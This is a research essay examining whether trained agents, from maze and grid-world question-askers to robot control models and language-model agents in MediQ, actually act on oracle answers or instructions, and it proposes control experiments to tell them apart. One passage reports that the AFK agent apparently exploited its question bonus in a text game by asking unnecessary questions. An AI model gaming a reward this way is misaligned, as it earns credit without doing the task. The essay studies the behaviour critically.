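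Unfamiliar replies make the drop larger than the loss of information alone would, and learning to ignore them makes it smaller. The answers may therefore have contributed more or less than the 29 per cent.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Any of three agents could have produced the published scores. The first acts on what the answers mean. The second ignores them. Its lead comes from the extra machinery, and its drop under the random oracle was due to chance. The third doesn't use the content of the answers either, but unfamiliar replies disrupt its behaviour. The table shows what each would do under six controls.

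| Control | Acts on the meaning | Ignores the replies | Is disturbed by unfamiliar replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same blank reply every time | Score falls | No change | Score falls if the blank is new to it |
| Random replies at their natural frequencies | Score falls | No change | Little change |
| Replies from another episode | Score falls, and the agent heads for where the other maze's goal was | No change | Little change |
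| Reversed replies | Score falls further, and the agent heads the wrong way | No change | Little change |
| Random replies with frozen weights | Score falls and stays low | No change | Score falls and stays low |
| Training with a random oracle from the start | Does worse than the original agent | Does as well as the original agent | Does as well as the original agent |

**A blank reply** carries no information and doesn't contradict itself. In text, it can be the word "Unknown", which one medical experiment used for patients' replies. The maze oracle's code has no neutral value, so the best choice may be to answer "false" every time, since the agent has already encountered that reply.

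Gao and colleagues ran a partial version of this control by having their household robot's oracle withhold half of its answers to one type of question. With a questioner that picked question types at random, and so could not adapt, success in unfamiliar rooms fell from 28.4 per cent to between 26.0 and 26.2 per cent, depending on which type was withheld. Only about one answer in six was missing, yet the robot lost more than a fifth of its lead over the version trained on instructions alone, which succeeded 18.3 per cent of the time. With the trained questioner, success fell less, by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points from 33.6 per cent, which Gao and colleagues attribute to its switching to other types of question. However, each rate comes from 1,363 tasks and has a sampling error of more than a percentage point, so none of these drops is convincing on its own.

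Blank instructions can also show what an agent does by default. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave empty instructions to six trained versions of robot control models that turn images and words into movements. The robot started moving in every episode, and with five of the six versions it often completed a task that nobody had specified. If a robot can complete the right task without an instruction, its success with one is poor evidence that it used the words.

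**Random replies at their natural frequencies** avoid the problem of unfamiliar input. For each question, the experimenter draws "true" and "false" in the proportions a truthful oracle would produce across many mazes, so the question "Green goal is south" never receives the reply "undefined".

Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021) came close to this in *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*. Two agents, an oracle with a map and a navigator with a camera, learned to exchange short numerical messages rather than words while the navigator searched realistic buildings for coloured cylinders. In searches for three cylinders, the navigator found 63 per cent of them with one message format and 70 per cent with another. A navigator without an oracle found 26 per cent.

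For the first format, the researchers replaced each message with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the real ones. The navigator then found 28 per cent of the cylinders. It lost about 95 per cent of its lead, whereas the loss in the maze was 29 per cent, so the extra machinery contributed almost nothing in the cylinder task without real messages. In the second format, each message was a pair of probabilities, and the result fell to 24 per cent when these were random. That navigator did somewhat worse than the one without an oracle on searches for one, two or three cylinders, but slightly better on longer searches. Real messages in this format were mostly close to 0 or 1, so random values may have been unfamiliar, or the navigator may have followed them in the wrong direction.

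**Replies from another episode** preserve both the frequencies of the answers and their consistency with one another. The experimenter records the oracle's answer to each question in one maze and replays it when the agent asks the same question in a different maze. Without this matching, a question about the goal might receive a reply about a door. An agent that acts on the answers should head for where the first maze's goal was, much as a transplanted memory sent agents to another room's key.

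Freezing the weights keeps the agent from adapting. It would probably lower every score in the four-room mazes, because the agents learned there too, so the test has to compare frozen agents given true replies with frozen agents given random ones. Running the test with learning switched on and plotting the scores over time would also help. If the agent did badly at first with random replies and then recovered, it had probably depended on the replies, or been disturbed by them, and then learned to discount them.

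**Training with a random oracle from the start** would provide the comparison the baseline was meant to provide. This agent would have the same language model, inputs and question rewards, which the program would still base on the actual question. Only the replies would be useless. If the agent scored about 0.7 in the four-room mazes, true answers would have contributed little at any stage. A score near the baseline's 0.202 would mean that true answers had been essential, either during the test or earlier, while the agent was learning to get around.

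Researchers studying dialogue and navigation have more often retrained a model with the language removed. In *The RobotSlang Benchmark* (2020), a robot has to infer its next moves from a dialogue between two people. A model trained and tested with the dialogue left empty did not differ significantly from the full model on the test set. *RMM* (2020) raises a similar suspicion that models that navigate well despite weak language may have learned to search rather than to use dialogue.

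Nguyen and Daumé (2019), in *Help, Anna!*, found a clearer benefit from words. Their agent looked for objects in realistic homes and could request help from simulated assistants, who replied with a written instruction and a picture of the place it led to. In unfamiliar homes, the agent succeeded in 8.10 per cent of tasks without help, 31.88 per cent with only the picture and 47.45 per cent with both. The words therefore account for about 40 per cent of the gain. In homes the agent knew from training they account for only 5 per cent, largely, according to Nguyen and Daumé, because it could memorise those homes. (They later repeated the evaluation in a way that removed some randomness, and report that their conclusions still hold.)

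In their simulator, a request for help also takes the agent to the start of the assistant's route, so part of the remaining gain may come from that move rather than from the picture. An agent could benefit from the move even if it ignored the reply.

### Why reversed answers are the sharpest test

Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the goal is either to the left or to the right, and follows the oracle's directions 90 per cent of the time. It chooses the correct side 90 per cent of the time with true replies, 50 per cent with random ones and 10 per cent with reversed ones. An agent that guesses, whether because it ignores the replies or because it is confused, is right half the time in every case. Only reversed replies take the first agent below that level. Most other explanations predict a lower score when the replies are replaced, but they don't predict that the agent will systematically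 go to the wrong place.

Reversing the replies also makes the effect easier to detect. The gap between true and reversed replies is 80 percentage points, twice the gap between true and random replies, so the experimenter needs well under a quarter as many trials.

Swapping "true" and "false" changes how often each reply occurs and can make the replies contradict each other. If the agent asks about each of four directions, a truthful oracle says "true" once and "false" three times. A reversed oracle says "true" three times, which puts the goal in three directions at once. A better method is to pick a false location for the goal and have the oracle answer as though the goal were there. The replies then keep roughly their usual frequencies and never contradict each other. This method also gives a specific prediction to test, since an agent that acts on the meaning of the replies should go to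 the false location.

The agent's weights must be frozen here, because an agent that kept learning could work out that "true" now means "false". Reversed replies contain as much information as true ones once the reversal is known, so the agent's score might recover completely even though it was using every reply.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ. The researchers studied four robot control models with frozen weights. In one set of simulated tasks, each scene contained six objects and the instruction named the one to pick up. With the original instructions, the robots succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, success fell to between 49.2 and 87.0 per cent, depending on the model. This result alone might suggest that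 the robots used the instruction to choose the object.

The researchers then named a different object in the same scene, visible and within reach. The robots still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of attempts, and for the newly named one in only 0.5 to 13.0 per cent. A similar experiment, in which two of the models controlled real robots, gave much the same result. The words affected how well the robots performed but seldom which object they took. By the definitions used here, the robots used the instruction but showed little grounding. The random oracle in the maze corresponds to the unrelated sentence, so even a large and statistically significant drop would not have shown whether the agent acted on what the replies meant.

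In another experiment, reported in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) had language models move through small grids with written advice about the route. On two grids, the models reached the goal 78.8 per cent of the time with helpful advice and 3.8 per cent with misleading advice. To see how models did without advice, Satla and Nagaraj added a no-advice condition on 96 further maps. Compared with no advice, misleading advice lowered the success rates of two older models, Command A by 18.75 percentage points and GPT-4.1-mini by 13.54. This happened even when the whole map and all the rewards were visible. Distraction could account for some of the loss, and checking whether the failed routes led where the advice pointed would help to rule that out.

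When Patel and colleagues sent their navigator random messages only while its goal was in view, its overall performance did not change. When they instead placed a wrong object in the scene and left the oracle's map unchanged, the navigator found only 29 per cent of its goals, apparently because it relied on its camera rather than the oracle's correct messages. An experimenter who replaced answers only when the goal was in view would have wrongly concluded that the navigator never used them. Answer-replacement tests therefore need to include situations in which the agent can't get the same information by looking.

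## Tasks that can be solved without asking and tasks that cannot

How much an agent loses by ignoring an answer depends on how well it could have done without one. The value of an answer is the gap between the best average reward an agent could earn with it and the best it could earn without it:

$$V(q)=\sum_{\eta}P(\eta)\,\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}[R\mid \pi,\eta]\;-\;\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}[R\mid \pi]$$

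Here $R$ is the reward for an episode, $\pi$ is a policy, and $P(\eta)$ is the probability that question $q$ gets reply $\eta$. In the first term, the agent can choose a different policy for each reply, while in the second it has to follow one policy whatever the truth is. The value is never negative, because an agent can always ignore a reply. It is zero if the same policy is best after every reply.

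Suppose a toy is in one of two boxes and the agent may open only one. It finds the toy half the time by guessing and every time with a truthful answer, so if finding the toy earns a reward of 1, the answer raises its expected reward by 0.5. If the agent may open both boxes, the answer only helps it avoid opening the wrong one first.

Murphy and colleagues' mazes are like the second case. Their rooms form a chain, so an agent that keeps going through the next unopened door will reach the goal. Under the published formula, an agent has 100 steps in a four-room maze, and each step saved adds 0.009 to the reward. If the oracle's answers shortened a route from 40 steps to 32, they would add about 0.07, so an agent that explores well can ignore the oracle and lose little reward.

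But the baseline's score of 0.202 in those mazes suggests that exploring well was hard to learn. The value of an answer compares the best possible policies with and without it, and training may find neither. An answer worth little to a perfect explorer could be worth a lot to an agent that keeps getting stuck in the second room. Training could therefore produce a high score either by teaching the agent to use the answers or by teaching it to explore, so the low value doesn't show that Murphy and colleagues' agent ignored the oracle.

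### Two suitcases and a danger zone

In *Asking for Knowledge*, Liu and colleagues built tasks of both kinds. Their grid world, Q-BabyAI, has four basic tasks:

- **Object in Box.** The agent has to find, say, Mary's toy. There are two suitcases with a toy in each, and the agent knows neither which toy is Mary's nor which suitcase holds it. Opening either suitcase ends the episode.
- **Danger.** The agent has to reach a green square, but stepping on tiles of one colour ends the episode. The dangerous colour changes from episode to episode.
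- **Go to Favorite.** Somebody's favourite toy is in one of nine rooms, and the agent can search them all.
- **Open Door.** One of three keys opens a door, and the agent can try each key.

The software shuffles names, colours and positions in every episode, so the agent can't memorise that Mary's toy is in the red suitcase. A query consists of a question word, an adjective and a noun. The oracle replies with a short text if it has a matching fact and otherwise says that it doesn't know. It also answers questions unrelated to the task, such as ones about Tim's toy. These agents choose at each step whether to ask or act, whereas Murphy and colleagues' agent has to ask before every move.

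Liu and colleagues compared an agent that couldn't ask questions, a plain agent that could, and their own design, AFK. The table gives success rates and, for tasks that can be solved by exploring, the average number of steps.

| Task | Cannot ask | Plain asking agent | AFK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in Box | 50.5% | 49.8% | 100% |
| Danger | 68.3% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Go to Favorite | 98.9% (30.2 steps) | 99.3% (26.7 steps) | 100% (16.8 steps) |
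| Open Door | 99.7% (26.2 steps) | 85.3% (36.8 steps) | 100% (20.6 steps) |

In Object in Box, the answers raise the success rate by 50 percentage points. In Go to Favorite, they save about 13 steps but hardly change the success rate. In Danger, the agent that can't ask succeeds more than half the time, presumably because some layouts let it reach the green square without crossing any coloured tiles.

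Success rates for Go to Favorite and Open Door combined are harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues report two conflicting sets of figures. Their main results give 84.1 per cent for the agent that can't ask and 94.0 for the plain asking agent, but their appendix gives 10.8 and 10.2 per cent for the same task. The lower figures fit better with the average episode length in the appendix, which is about 203 steps for these agents out of what appears to be a limit of 225. If the lower figures are right, exploring is enough for each task alone but rarely for both together in the time allowed.

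### An agent that stopped asking

The plain agent did no better than chance in Object in Box, although the answers would have doubled its success rate. Liu and colleagues examined its queries and found that it had learned not to ask at all. Even when answers are valuable enough to give an agent a reason to ask, it may never learn during training which questions lead to reward.

The size of the query language may explain this. The agent can form 1,056 queries from 2 question words, 22 adjectives and 24 nouns, and only three of them help in Object in Box. Until the agent finds those queries, combines the replies and opens the right suitcase, asking uses up a step and brings no more reward than guessing.

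Given this, it is odd that the plain agent beat the agent that couldn't ask by 5.5 percentage points in Danger. Variation between the five runs would not easily explain a gap that large. Liu and colleagues write that the plain agent issued no queries "in all tasks", though they report query quality only for three combined tasks. If it asked nothing in Danger either, the gain came from having the components for asking. Some of the gain in Murphy and colleagues' mazes may have come from the same source.

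AFK has three additions to help it learn. It keeps a notebook that groups replies by how much their wording overlaps, and it reads only the group that contains its instruction. A reply about Mary's toy joins that group, while a reply about Tim's toy usually doesn't. AFK can also use only adjectives and nouns from that group in its queries, so each answer supplies words for the next question. The third addition is a bonus, a form of question reward, for each new reply $v$ that joins the group $A_0$:

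$$b=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } v \text{ is in } A_0 \text{ and was not there before}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. Murphy and colleagues' agent could collect its question reward for the same question at every step, but AFK gets no bonus for receiving the same fact again. When Liu and colleagues removed the bonus, success in Object in Box fell from 100 to 49.8 per cent, and removing either of the other additions had nearly the same effect. When they combined three or four of the basic tasks, every agent succeeded in fewer than 5 per cent of episodes.

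*A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2021) made asking easier to learn in a different way. Its agent looks for objects in simulated houses. At each step it can move, or take a small penalty to request a description of where it is, a description of the goal, or an easier intermediate goal. The researchers trained the part that moves before the part that asks, and the replies come in a form that the moving part already takes as input. In unfamiliar houses, the agent succeeded up to seven times as often as it did without help. It also beat an agent that had perfect perception and a perfect description of the goal, because it could ask for easier intermediate goals.

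### Good questions and too many questions

For some tasks, Liu and colleagues listed the helpful queries and compared them with the ones AFK asked. Precision is the number of different helpful queries AFK asked divided by the total number of queries it asked, including repeats. Recall is the share of the listed queries that it asked. The F1 score combines the two.

| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
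|---|---|---|---|
| Object in Box + Open Door | 0.804 | 0.823 | 0.812 |
| Go to Favorite + Open Door | 0.771 | 0.560 | 0.601 |
| Danger + Go to Favorite | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

These scores would reveal when an agent fixates on one question, since asking one good question twenty times would give a precision of 0.05. That score would be a little unfair in the maze, where the same question may bring a new answer because the goal's direction can change as the agent moves. But the facts in Q-BabyAI stay the same throughout an episode.

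AFK's recall was lowest in the only combination where both parts can be solved by exploring. There it asked just over half of the helpful questions, yet it succeeded in 98.7 per cent of episodes. We would expect this if AFK asked less when answers were less useful, although three tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

The bonus may have caused the opposite problem in Q-TextWorld, a text game in which the agent gathers ingredients and sometimes has to chop, slice or dice them. In the hardest version, with two ingredients to cut, no agent ever won, but AFK's training reward, which included the bonus, still rose. Liu and colleagues suspect that AFK was exploiting the bonus by asking unnecessary questions, since the game offers many things to ask about. An episode lasts up to 20 steps and winning earns 1. If the bonus was 0.1 here too, an agent that heard a new related fact at every step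 could earn 2 without cooking anything. Liu and colleagues don't report how many questions AFK asked in this game, so their explanation is unconfirmed.

The bonus is close to the kind of added reward that Ng, Harada and Russell showed leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Its potential rises by 0.1 for each related fact. But their guarantee requires the potential to return to zero when the episode ends, and the AFK agent keeps its bonus. An agent that gathers more related facts therefore finishes with more reward, whether or not it needed them.

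The results for a single ingredient suggest how often the agents used the recipe. The agent that couldn't ask won 75.1 per cent of games when it only had to find the ingredient and 24.6 per cent when it also had to cut it. The second figure is about a third of the first, so the agent was apparently guessing among the three cuts. AFK won 85.1 per cent without cutting and 43.5 per cent with it. Guessing would have given it about 28 per cent with cutting, and reliable use of the recipe about 85. Its results with cutting varied a lot between runs, so it may have learned to use the recipe in some runs and kept guessing in others.

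In the text game, unlike the grid world, AFK can act only on objects named in its notebook. If it receives the reply that the parsley is in the oven, the word "oven" enters the notebook and AFK can now open the oven. The reply changes what the agent does, but partly through a rule that Liu and colleagues wrote into the program.

### What a perfect score proves

Success in a must-ask task can prove answer use without anyone tampering with the replies. Take Object in Box and suppose that Mary's toy is equally likely to be in the left or the right suitcase. If the agent's success rate is $s$, then

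$$P(\text{opens left}\mid\text{toy on left})-P(\text{opens left}\mid\text{toy on right})=2s-1$$

This difference is 0 at 50 per cent and 1 at 100 per cent. At 100 per cent, therefore, the agent's choice depends completely on where the toy is. The suitcases are closed, so the agent can only have learned this from the replies.

This argument fails if the game reveals the answer in some other way, for example by tending to put Mary's toy in the suitcase nearer the door. The agent that can't ask would probably have learned to exploit such a clue during its millions of training steps, but it stayed at 50.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues tested each run of AFK on 5,000 episodes, so luck can't explain AFK's score.

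In a can-explore task, high success doesn't prove that an agent uses the answers, because it can succeed whatever the oracle says. Fewer steps are some evidence of answer use, but better exploration would also save steps. In Go to Favorite, the plain agent needed fewer steps than the agent that couldn't ask, even though the plain agent may have asked nothing.

We can't tell from even a perfect score in Object in Box how far the agent has connected words with things. The task has only two names and six object colours, so the agent may have learned separately what to do after each familiar reply. AFK's notebook also makes some of the connections for the agent. It groups a reply about which toy is Mary's with a reply about where that toy is by comparing their wording, before any trained network is involved.

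New combinations of tasks are a better test. Liu and colleagues trained AFK on some pairs of tasks and tested it on a new pair whose tasks it had already encountered separately. It succeeded in 22.1 per cent of episodes of Object in Box with Danger and 35.6 per cent of Danger with Go to Favorite, while AFK agents trained directly on those pairs succeeded in 90.3 and 100 per cent. Some of what AFK had learned about asking carried over to the new pairs, since the plain agent almost never succeeded even after training on them. But much of it depended on the combinations AFK had trained on.

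### A maze without a safe question

Murphy and colleagues suggested testing their agent in mazes that don't all contain the same object. To learn why an agent asks the questions it does, researchers should also make the most common object different from the most informative one. The following maze would meet both conditions.

The agent starts in a central room with four closed doors, one in each direction. A prize lies behind one door, chosen at random, and opening any other door ends the episode. The agent has no word for the prize. It may ask three questions of the form "key is north" and then has to open a door. The rooms behind the doors can contain three other objects:

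- A grey box is in 90 per cent of mazes, in a random room.
- A key and a ball are each in 60 per cent of mazes. A sign in the central room shows a picture of one of them, which is the marker for that episode. If the marker is in the maze, it lies in the same room as the prize. The other object lies in a random room.

Without answers, the agent finds the prize 25 per cent of the time. Three questions are enough to locate the marker if the maze has one; otherwise the agent has to guess. It can therefore succeed in $0.6+0.4\times0.25=0.7$ of episodes, so answers about the marker can raise its success rate by 45 percentage points, while answers about the box don't raise it at all. But a question reward like the one in the 2022 study would favour questions about the box, because they are valid in 90 per cent of mazes and questions about the marker in only 60 per cent.

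| The agent's behaviour | What it asks about | Which door it opens | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seeks useful answers and acts on them | The marker, switching between key and ball with the sign | The marker's, if there is one | 70% |
| It seeks valid questions and ignores the replies | The box | One unrelated to the replies | 25% |
| It seeks valid questions and follows the replies | The box | The box's, if there is one | 25% |
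| It always asks about the key and follows the replies | The key, whatever the sign shows | The key's, if there is one | 47.5% |
| It asks useful questions and ignores the replies | The marker | One unrelated to the replies | 25% |

Three of these agents have the same success rate, so to tell them apart the experimenter also has to record which questions they ask and which doors they choose. An agent that follows the box uses the oracle's answers on almost every episode but gains nothing from them.

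Training some agents with the question reward and some without would show whether the reward causes the questions about the box. A score of 25 per cent would not be enough to show that the reward caused the failure, since Liu and colleagues' plain agent failed with no question reward. It would help to teach the agent to act on useful answers first, as Li and colleagues did with their film program and Gao and colleagues did with their household robot.

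Changing one rule turns this into a can-explore task. Suppose a wrong door costs six steps instead of ending the episode, and the reward follows Murphy and colleagues' formula with 100 steps allowed. An agent without answers opens 1.5 wrong doors on average. Knowing where the marker is lets it avoid those doors in 60 per cent of mazes, which saves an average of 5.4 steps per maze and adds about 0.05 to the reward. The rooms and questions are the same, but the answers are worth about a ninth as much. If agents trained under the first rule used the replies and agents trained under the second did not, this difference in value would be the likely reason.

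### Robots that can guess the instruction

Robotics researchers have run into the same problem with robots that follow written instructions. An instruction, like an answer, is useful only if the robot couldn't have worked out what to do by looking. The comparison with the maze is loose, because most of these robots receive instructions instead of answers to their own questions, and learn by copying demonstrations instead of from reward. One exception is the agent in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), which works without demonstrations or training.

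A robot model can often succeed without instructions. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a model without ever giving it the instructions. Over 24 simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model trained with them. In these tasks, a model can usually infer what to do from what is on the table. They repeated the experiment on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. In three of its four groups, each scene goes with a single task, and the model without instructions succeeded 86.0 to 99.6 per cent of the time. In the fourth, called Goal, several tasks share one scene, and it succeeded 9.8 per cent of the time, compared with 97.4 per cent with instructions.

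Lian and colleagues explain this with an inequality from information theory, in which $\ell$ is the instruction, $a$ the action and $v$ what the robot sees:

$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

The left side measures how closely actions and instructions are linked once we know the scene, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction still is. If the scene determines the instruction, both are zero, and a robot cannot learn to use the instruction from the demonstrations. Likewise, an agent cannot learn to use an oracle's replies if it can already predict them from its view and memory.

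Even when a robot needs to be told its task, it may not need the instruction in words. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that can't read, giving it a number identifying the task in place of each instruction. It succeeded in 98.8 per cent of the Goal tasks, close to the best published result of 99.5. So a robot must know which Goal task it has been given, but a number tells it that about as well as a written instruction. Jiang, Tan and colleagues add that a model with a high score may still have broader abilities, which the score alone can't establish.

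*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), by Fang, Feng and colleagues, tested robot models in familiar scenes from LIBERO but asked for something other than the usual task. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7 per cent of attempts and the object from its old task in 83.6 per cent. π0.5 did better, touching the requested object in 30.8 per cent and the old one in 65.6 per cent. In one set of scenes, the researchers then removed the object from the old task. Averaged over three models, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0 to 64.4 per cent. The robots had some ability to follow the new instruction, but the familiar object had interfered.

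### From the word straight to the movement

A robot can respond to the instruction and still fail. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found robots that respond to an object's name by reaching for where that object used to be. They tested six models in two ways. When they swapped the requested object with another one, five models almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old position, and π0.5 usually did. This habit could have been tied to the scene or to the instruction, so they also left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object. Three models still went to the place from the scene's original task. The other three, including π0.5, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training.

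The second group used the instruction, since they went to a different place when given a different name. But they had learned to associate the name with a movement and often didn't look for the object itself. In the training scenes, that movement led to the right place anyway.

Zhang, Li and colleagues separated the two effects in π0.5, where the instruction can affect the robot's movements directly or through the part of the model that processes images, which helps to locate the named object. In 200 episodes with a moved object, the robot reached it 29 times. This fell to 0 when the researchers blocked the route through the images and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route instead. The robot was therefore already using what it saw to find the named object, but the learned movement usually overrode this. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, with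 the robot reaching the object in 199 of 200 episodes, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the conflict.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar case with a choice between two objects. The robots had learned to move down for "red", and the researchers rearranged the scene so that the red object was at the top. A model called GR00T-N1.6 picked the correct object 5 per cent of the time when asked for red and 5 per cent when asked for blue. A robot that ignored the colour word would choose the same way after both instructions, so its two success rates would add up to 100 per cent. GR00T-N1.6's rates add up to only 10 per cent, so the word strongly affected its choice but almost always led it to the wrong object. The rates for π0.5 were 70 and 35 per cent, which add up to 105 per cent, close to the total for a robot that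 ignored the word.

*InstructMove* (2026) is one of several recent benchmarks whose tasks a robot can't complete without the instruction. *RoboFollow* (2026), by Guo, Xie and colleagues, is another. They measured the uncertainty about the task that remains once the robot has seen the scene as 3.78 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 14 equally likely tasks, compared with 0.88 bits, or fewer than two tasks, for LIBERO. In scenes that tested phrases such as "to the left of", π0.5 scored 99.1 per cent for going after the right object in familiar arrangements but 16.0 per cent when the instruction was blank, so it needed the instruction. But when the researchers swapped the objects' positions and kept the instruction the same, its score fell to 45.5 per cent, and the score of an older model, π0, fell from 98.2 per cent to zero.

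Better language understanding didn't solve the problem. Guo, Xie and colleagues gave a vision-and-language model 20 questions about the objects, colours and positions in one scene, and it answered 19 correctly. They then trained a robot model built on it, which scored 67.9 per cent in familiar arrangements and 6.3 per cent after the objects changed places. Training on more varied layouts might have helped, because a robot that finds the same object in many places can't rely on one remembered movement, but they did not train any robot that way.

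Finer details of an instruction can also have little effect. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), telling a robot to pick up a pan "by the handle" made no significant difference to how often it held the pan in the right place. *RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots follow such details by keeping the starting scene the same and changing only the instruction, such as the order in which to press switches or how far to open something. It tested four models, including GPT-6 Astra and another general-purpose model, neither of which was trained on the tasks. All four completed tasks more often than they carried them out as instructed.

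## Language-model agents trained to ask and to search

Murphy and colleagues' agent could write grammatical questions when it entered the maze, but nothing connected its words to what it saw. A large language model, by contrast, has already learned from its training text how people phrase useful questions and what most replies mean. Reinforcement learning can still turn it into an agent that asks questions that yield little information, or that reaches much the same conclusion whatever the reply.

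Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, found agents that both stop asking informative questions and fail to absorb the information they have received. They call this state "information self-locking."

### Asking and updating

In one of their tasks, MediQ, the agent reads a short description of a patient and a medical question with four possible answers. It can then question the patient, played by a second language model. The agent gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5, and alternates between asking one question and revising the scores. The only reward comes at the end, if the final answer is correct.

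This format lets Zou and colleagues measure two abilities separately. Action selection is choosing what to ask, and they score each question by the number of new clinical facts in the reply. Belief tracking is revising the scores after the reply. They measure it by the change in the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival:

$$BT_t=\Delta\Big(w_t^{\text{correct}}-\max_{j\neq\text{correct}}w_t^{\,j}\Big)$$

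If the correct answer's score rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the other scores don't change, $BT_t$ is 0.2. This measure requires more than answer use, because the revision has to move towards the truth. But it doesn't show that the reply caused the revision, since the agent may have drawn a better conclusion from the opening description.

In another task, the agent must work out a person's taste in films. It picks two films and a few of their attributes, and a program reports which film the person would prefer on those attributes alone. The question is informative only if each film is better than the other on at least one attribute, because otherwise the answer is obvious in advance. Belief tracking measures how much closer the agent's estimate gets to the person's true preferences.

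During ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents' rewards rose in both tasks and their belief tracking improved a little. Their questions did not become more informative, and sometimes became less so. In a version of the film task with three attributes per question, the trained agent's questions scored an average of 0.049 out of a possible 1.

### How each weakness hides the other

Suppose a patient has been taking isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, for six months. In one attempt, the agent learns this by asking about medicines. In another, it asks something the patient can't answer. If the agent revises its scores in the same way both times, it gives the same diagnosis and earns the same reward, so training doesn't favour the better question. If the agent asks only questions the patient can't answer, good and bad ways of handling information lead to the same result, so training doesn't favour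 the good ones either.

Zou and colleagues express this as a limit on the speed of learning. Let $I$ be the confidence in the truth that a perfect reasoner would gain from the agent's questions, and $C$ the total of the agent's own gains in confidence in the truth. With learning rate $\eta$ and positive constants $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$, one training step can improve them by at most about

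$$\Delta I\le\eta\,\alpha\,C,\qquad \Delta C\le\eta\,(\beta_I I+\beta_C C)$$

If $C$ is close to zero, the questions can hardly improve. If both quantities are close to zero, neither can rise quickly. Zou and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about how reward depends on confidence, that an agent starting in this region stays there for at least a certain number of steps. "Locking" is a little strong, because the proof shows that escape is slow, not that it is impossible.

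An experiment by Zou and colleagues supports the first half of the argument. They kept the questions and replies the same but had a stronger language model or a hand-written rule update the beliefs instead of the agent. The informativeness of the questions then correlated much more strongly with reward. Since only the updating had changed, the agent's own weak updating must have limited how much its better questions raised reward.

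The maze agent faced the same circular problem because it had to learn to ask and to act on the answers at the same time. A language model's fluency doesn't remove this problem, but it should make the model more likely to start outside the region where learning is slow.

### Replacing every reply with "Unknown"

Zou and colleagues replaced every reply in MediQ with "Unknown" to test whether training had changed how much the agent relied on the patient. They also measured belief consistency, which is how closely the agent kept to its initial judgement.

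| | Score with real replies | Score with "Unknown" | Drop | Belief consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 | 78.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 | 92.8 |

They conclude that training made the agent "stubborn" and led it to rely less on replies and more on the opening description. The smaller drop and the higher consistency both fit this reading.

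But the score without useful replies rose by 25 points, while the score with real replies rose by less than 20. The agent had become much better at answering from the opening description alone. Guessing among the four possible answers would score 25, and the untrained agent did little better than that without useful replies from the patient. After training, it could answer more than half the cases without them, which left fewer for the replies to help with.

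We can allow for this by looking only at the cases the agent got wrong when every reply was "Unknown". Before training, it missed 69.5 per cent of cases under that condition, and real replies reduced this by 10.75 points, about 15 per cent of the misses. After training, it missed 44.5 per cent, and real replies reduced this by 5.5 points, about 12 per cent of the misses. On this measure, its use of the replies barely changed.

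Chance may also account for some of the difference. All four scores are multiples of 0.25, which would fit a test of 400 cases. If the test had 400 cases, and we treat the four scores as independent samples, the difference between the two drops is only about one standard error. Using the same cases for all four scores would make the comparison more precise, but we would need the results for each case to know by how much.

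The consistency figures are better evidence of stubbornness. The agent was wrong almost half the time without replies, so it should have revised many of its first judgements when it received real ones, but it seldom did. However, its questions may have drawn out too little information to justify a revision. A clearer test would give the agent a decisive fact that contradicts its first judgement, such as a laboratory result that rules out its preferred diagnosis, and check whether its scores change.

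"Unknown" is a good choice of blank reply because the simulated patient already gives it when it can't answer a question. This makes the test easier to interpret than the maze test with its random oracle. Still, an agent that asked many unanswerable questions during training would have practiced coping with "Unknown", which could also make the drop smaller.

Zou and colleagues don't say which model they used for this test, and neither 41.25 nor 61.00 appears among their main MediQ results. In those results, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model, scored 39.00 before training and 50.50 after ordinary PPO training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a similar model, went from 35.25 to 63.50. The test's figures may come from another run or training method, so they describe one agent rather than a general effect of reinforcement learning.

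### Giving each step its own credit

Zou and colleagues' remedy, AREW, labels each question and each update as good, bad or neutral, and uses the labels to adjust the credit that the step receives. Normally, a training method such as PPO gives each step an advantage $A_t$, an estimate of how much better things turned out than expected. AREW changes this to

$$\hat A_t=A_t+\lambda u_t$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If an episode contains $n_+$ good steps and $n_-$ bad ones, $u_t$ is $1/n_+$ for each good step, $-1/n_-$ for each bad step and zero for the rest. With four good questions and two bad ones, each good question gains $\lambda/4$ and each bad one loses $\lambda/2$. The adjustments always add up to zero, so the agent can't collect more in total by asking extra questions that earn a good label, whereas it could with Murphy and colleagues' question reward.

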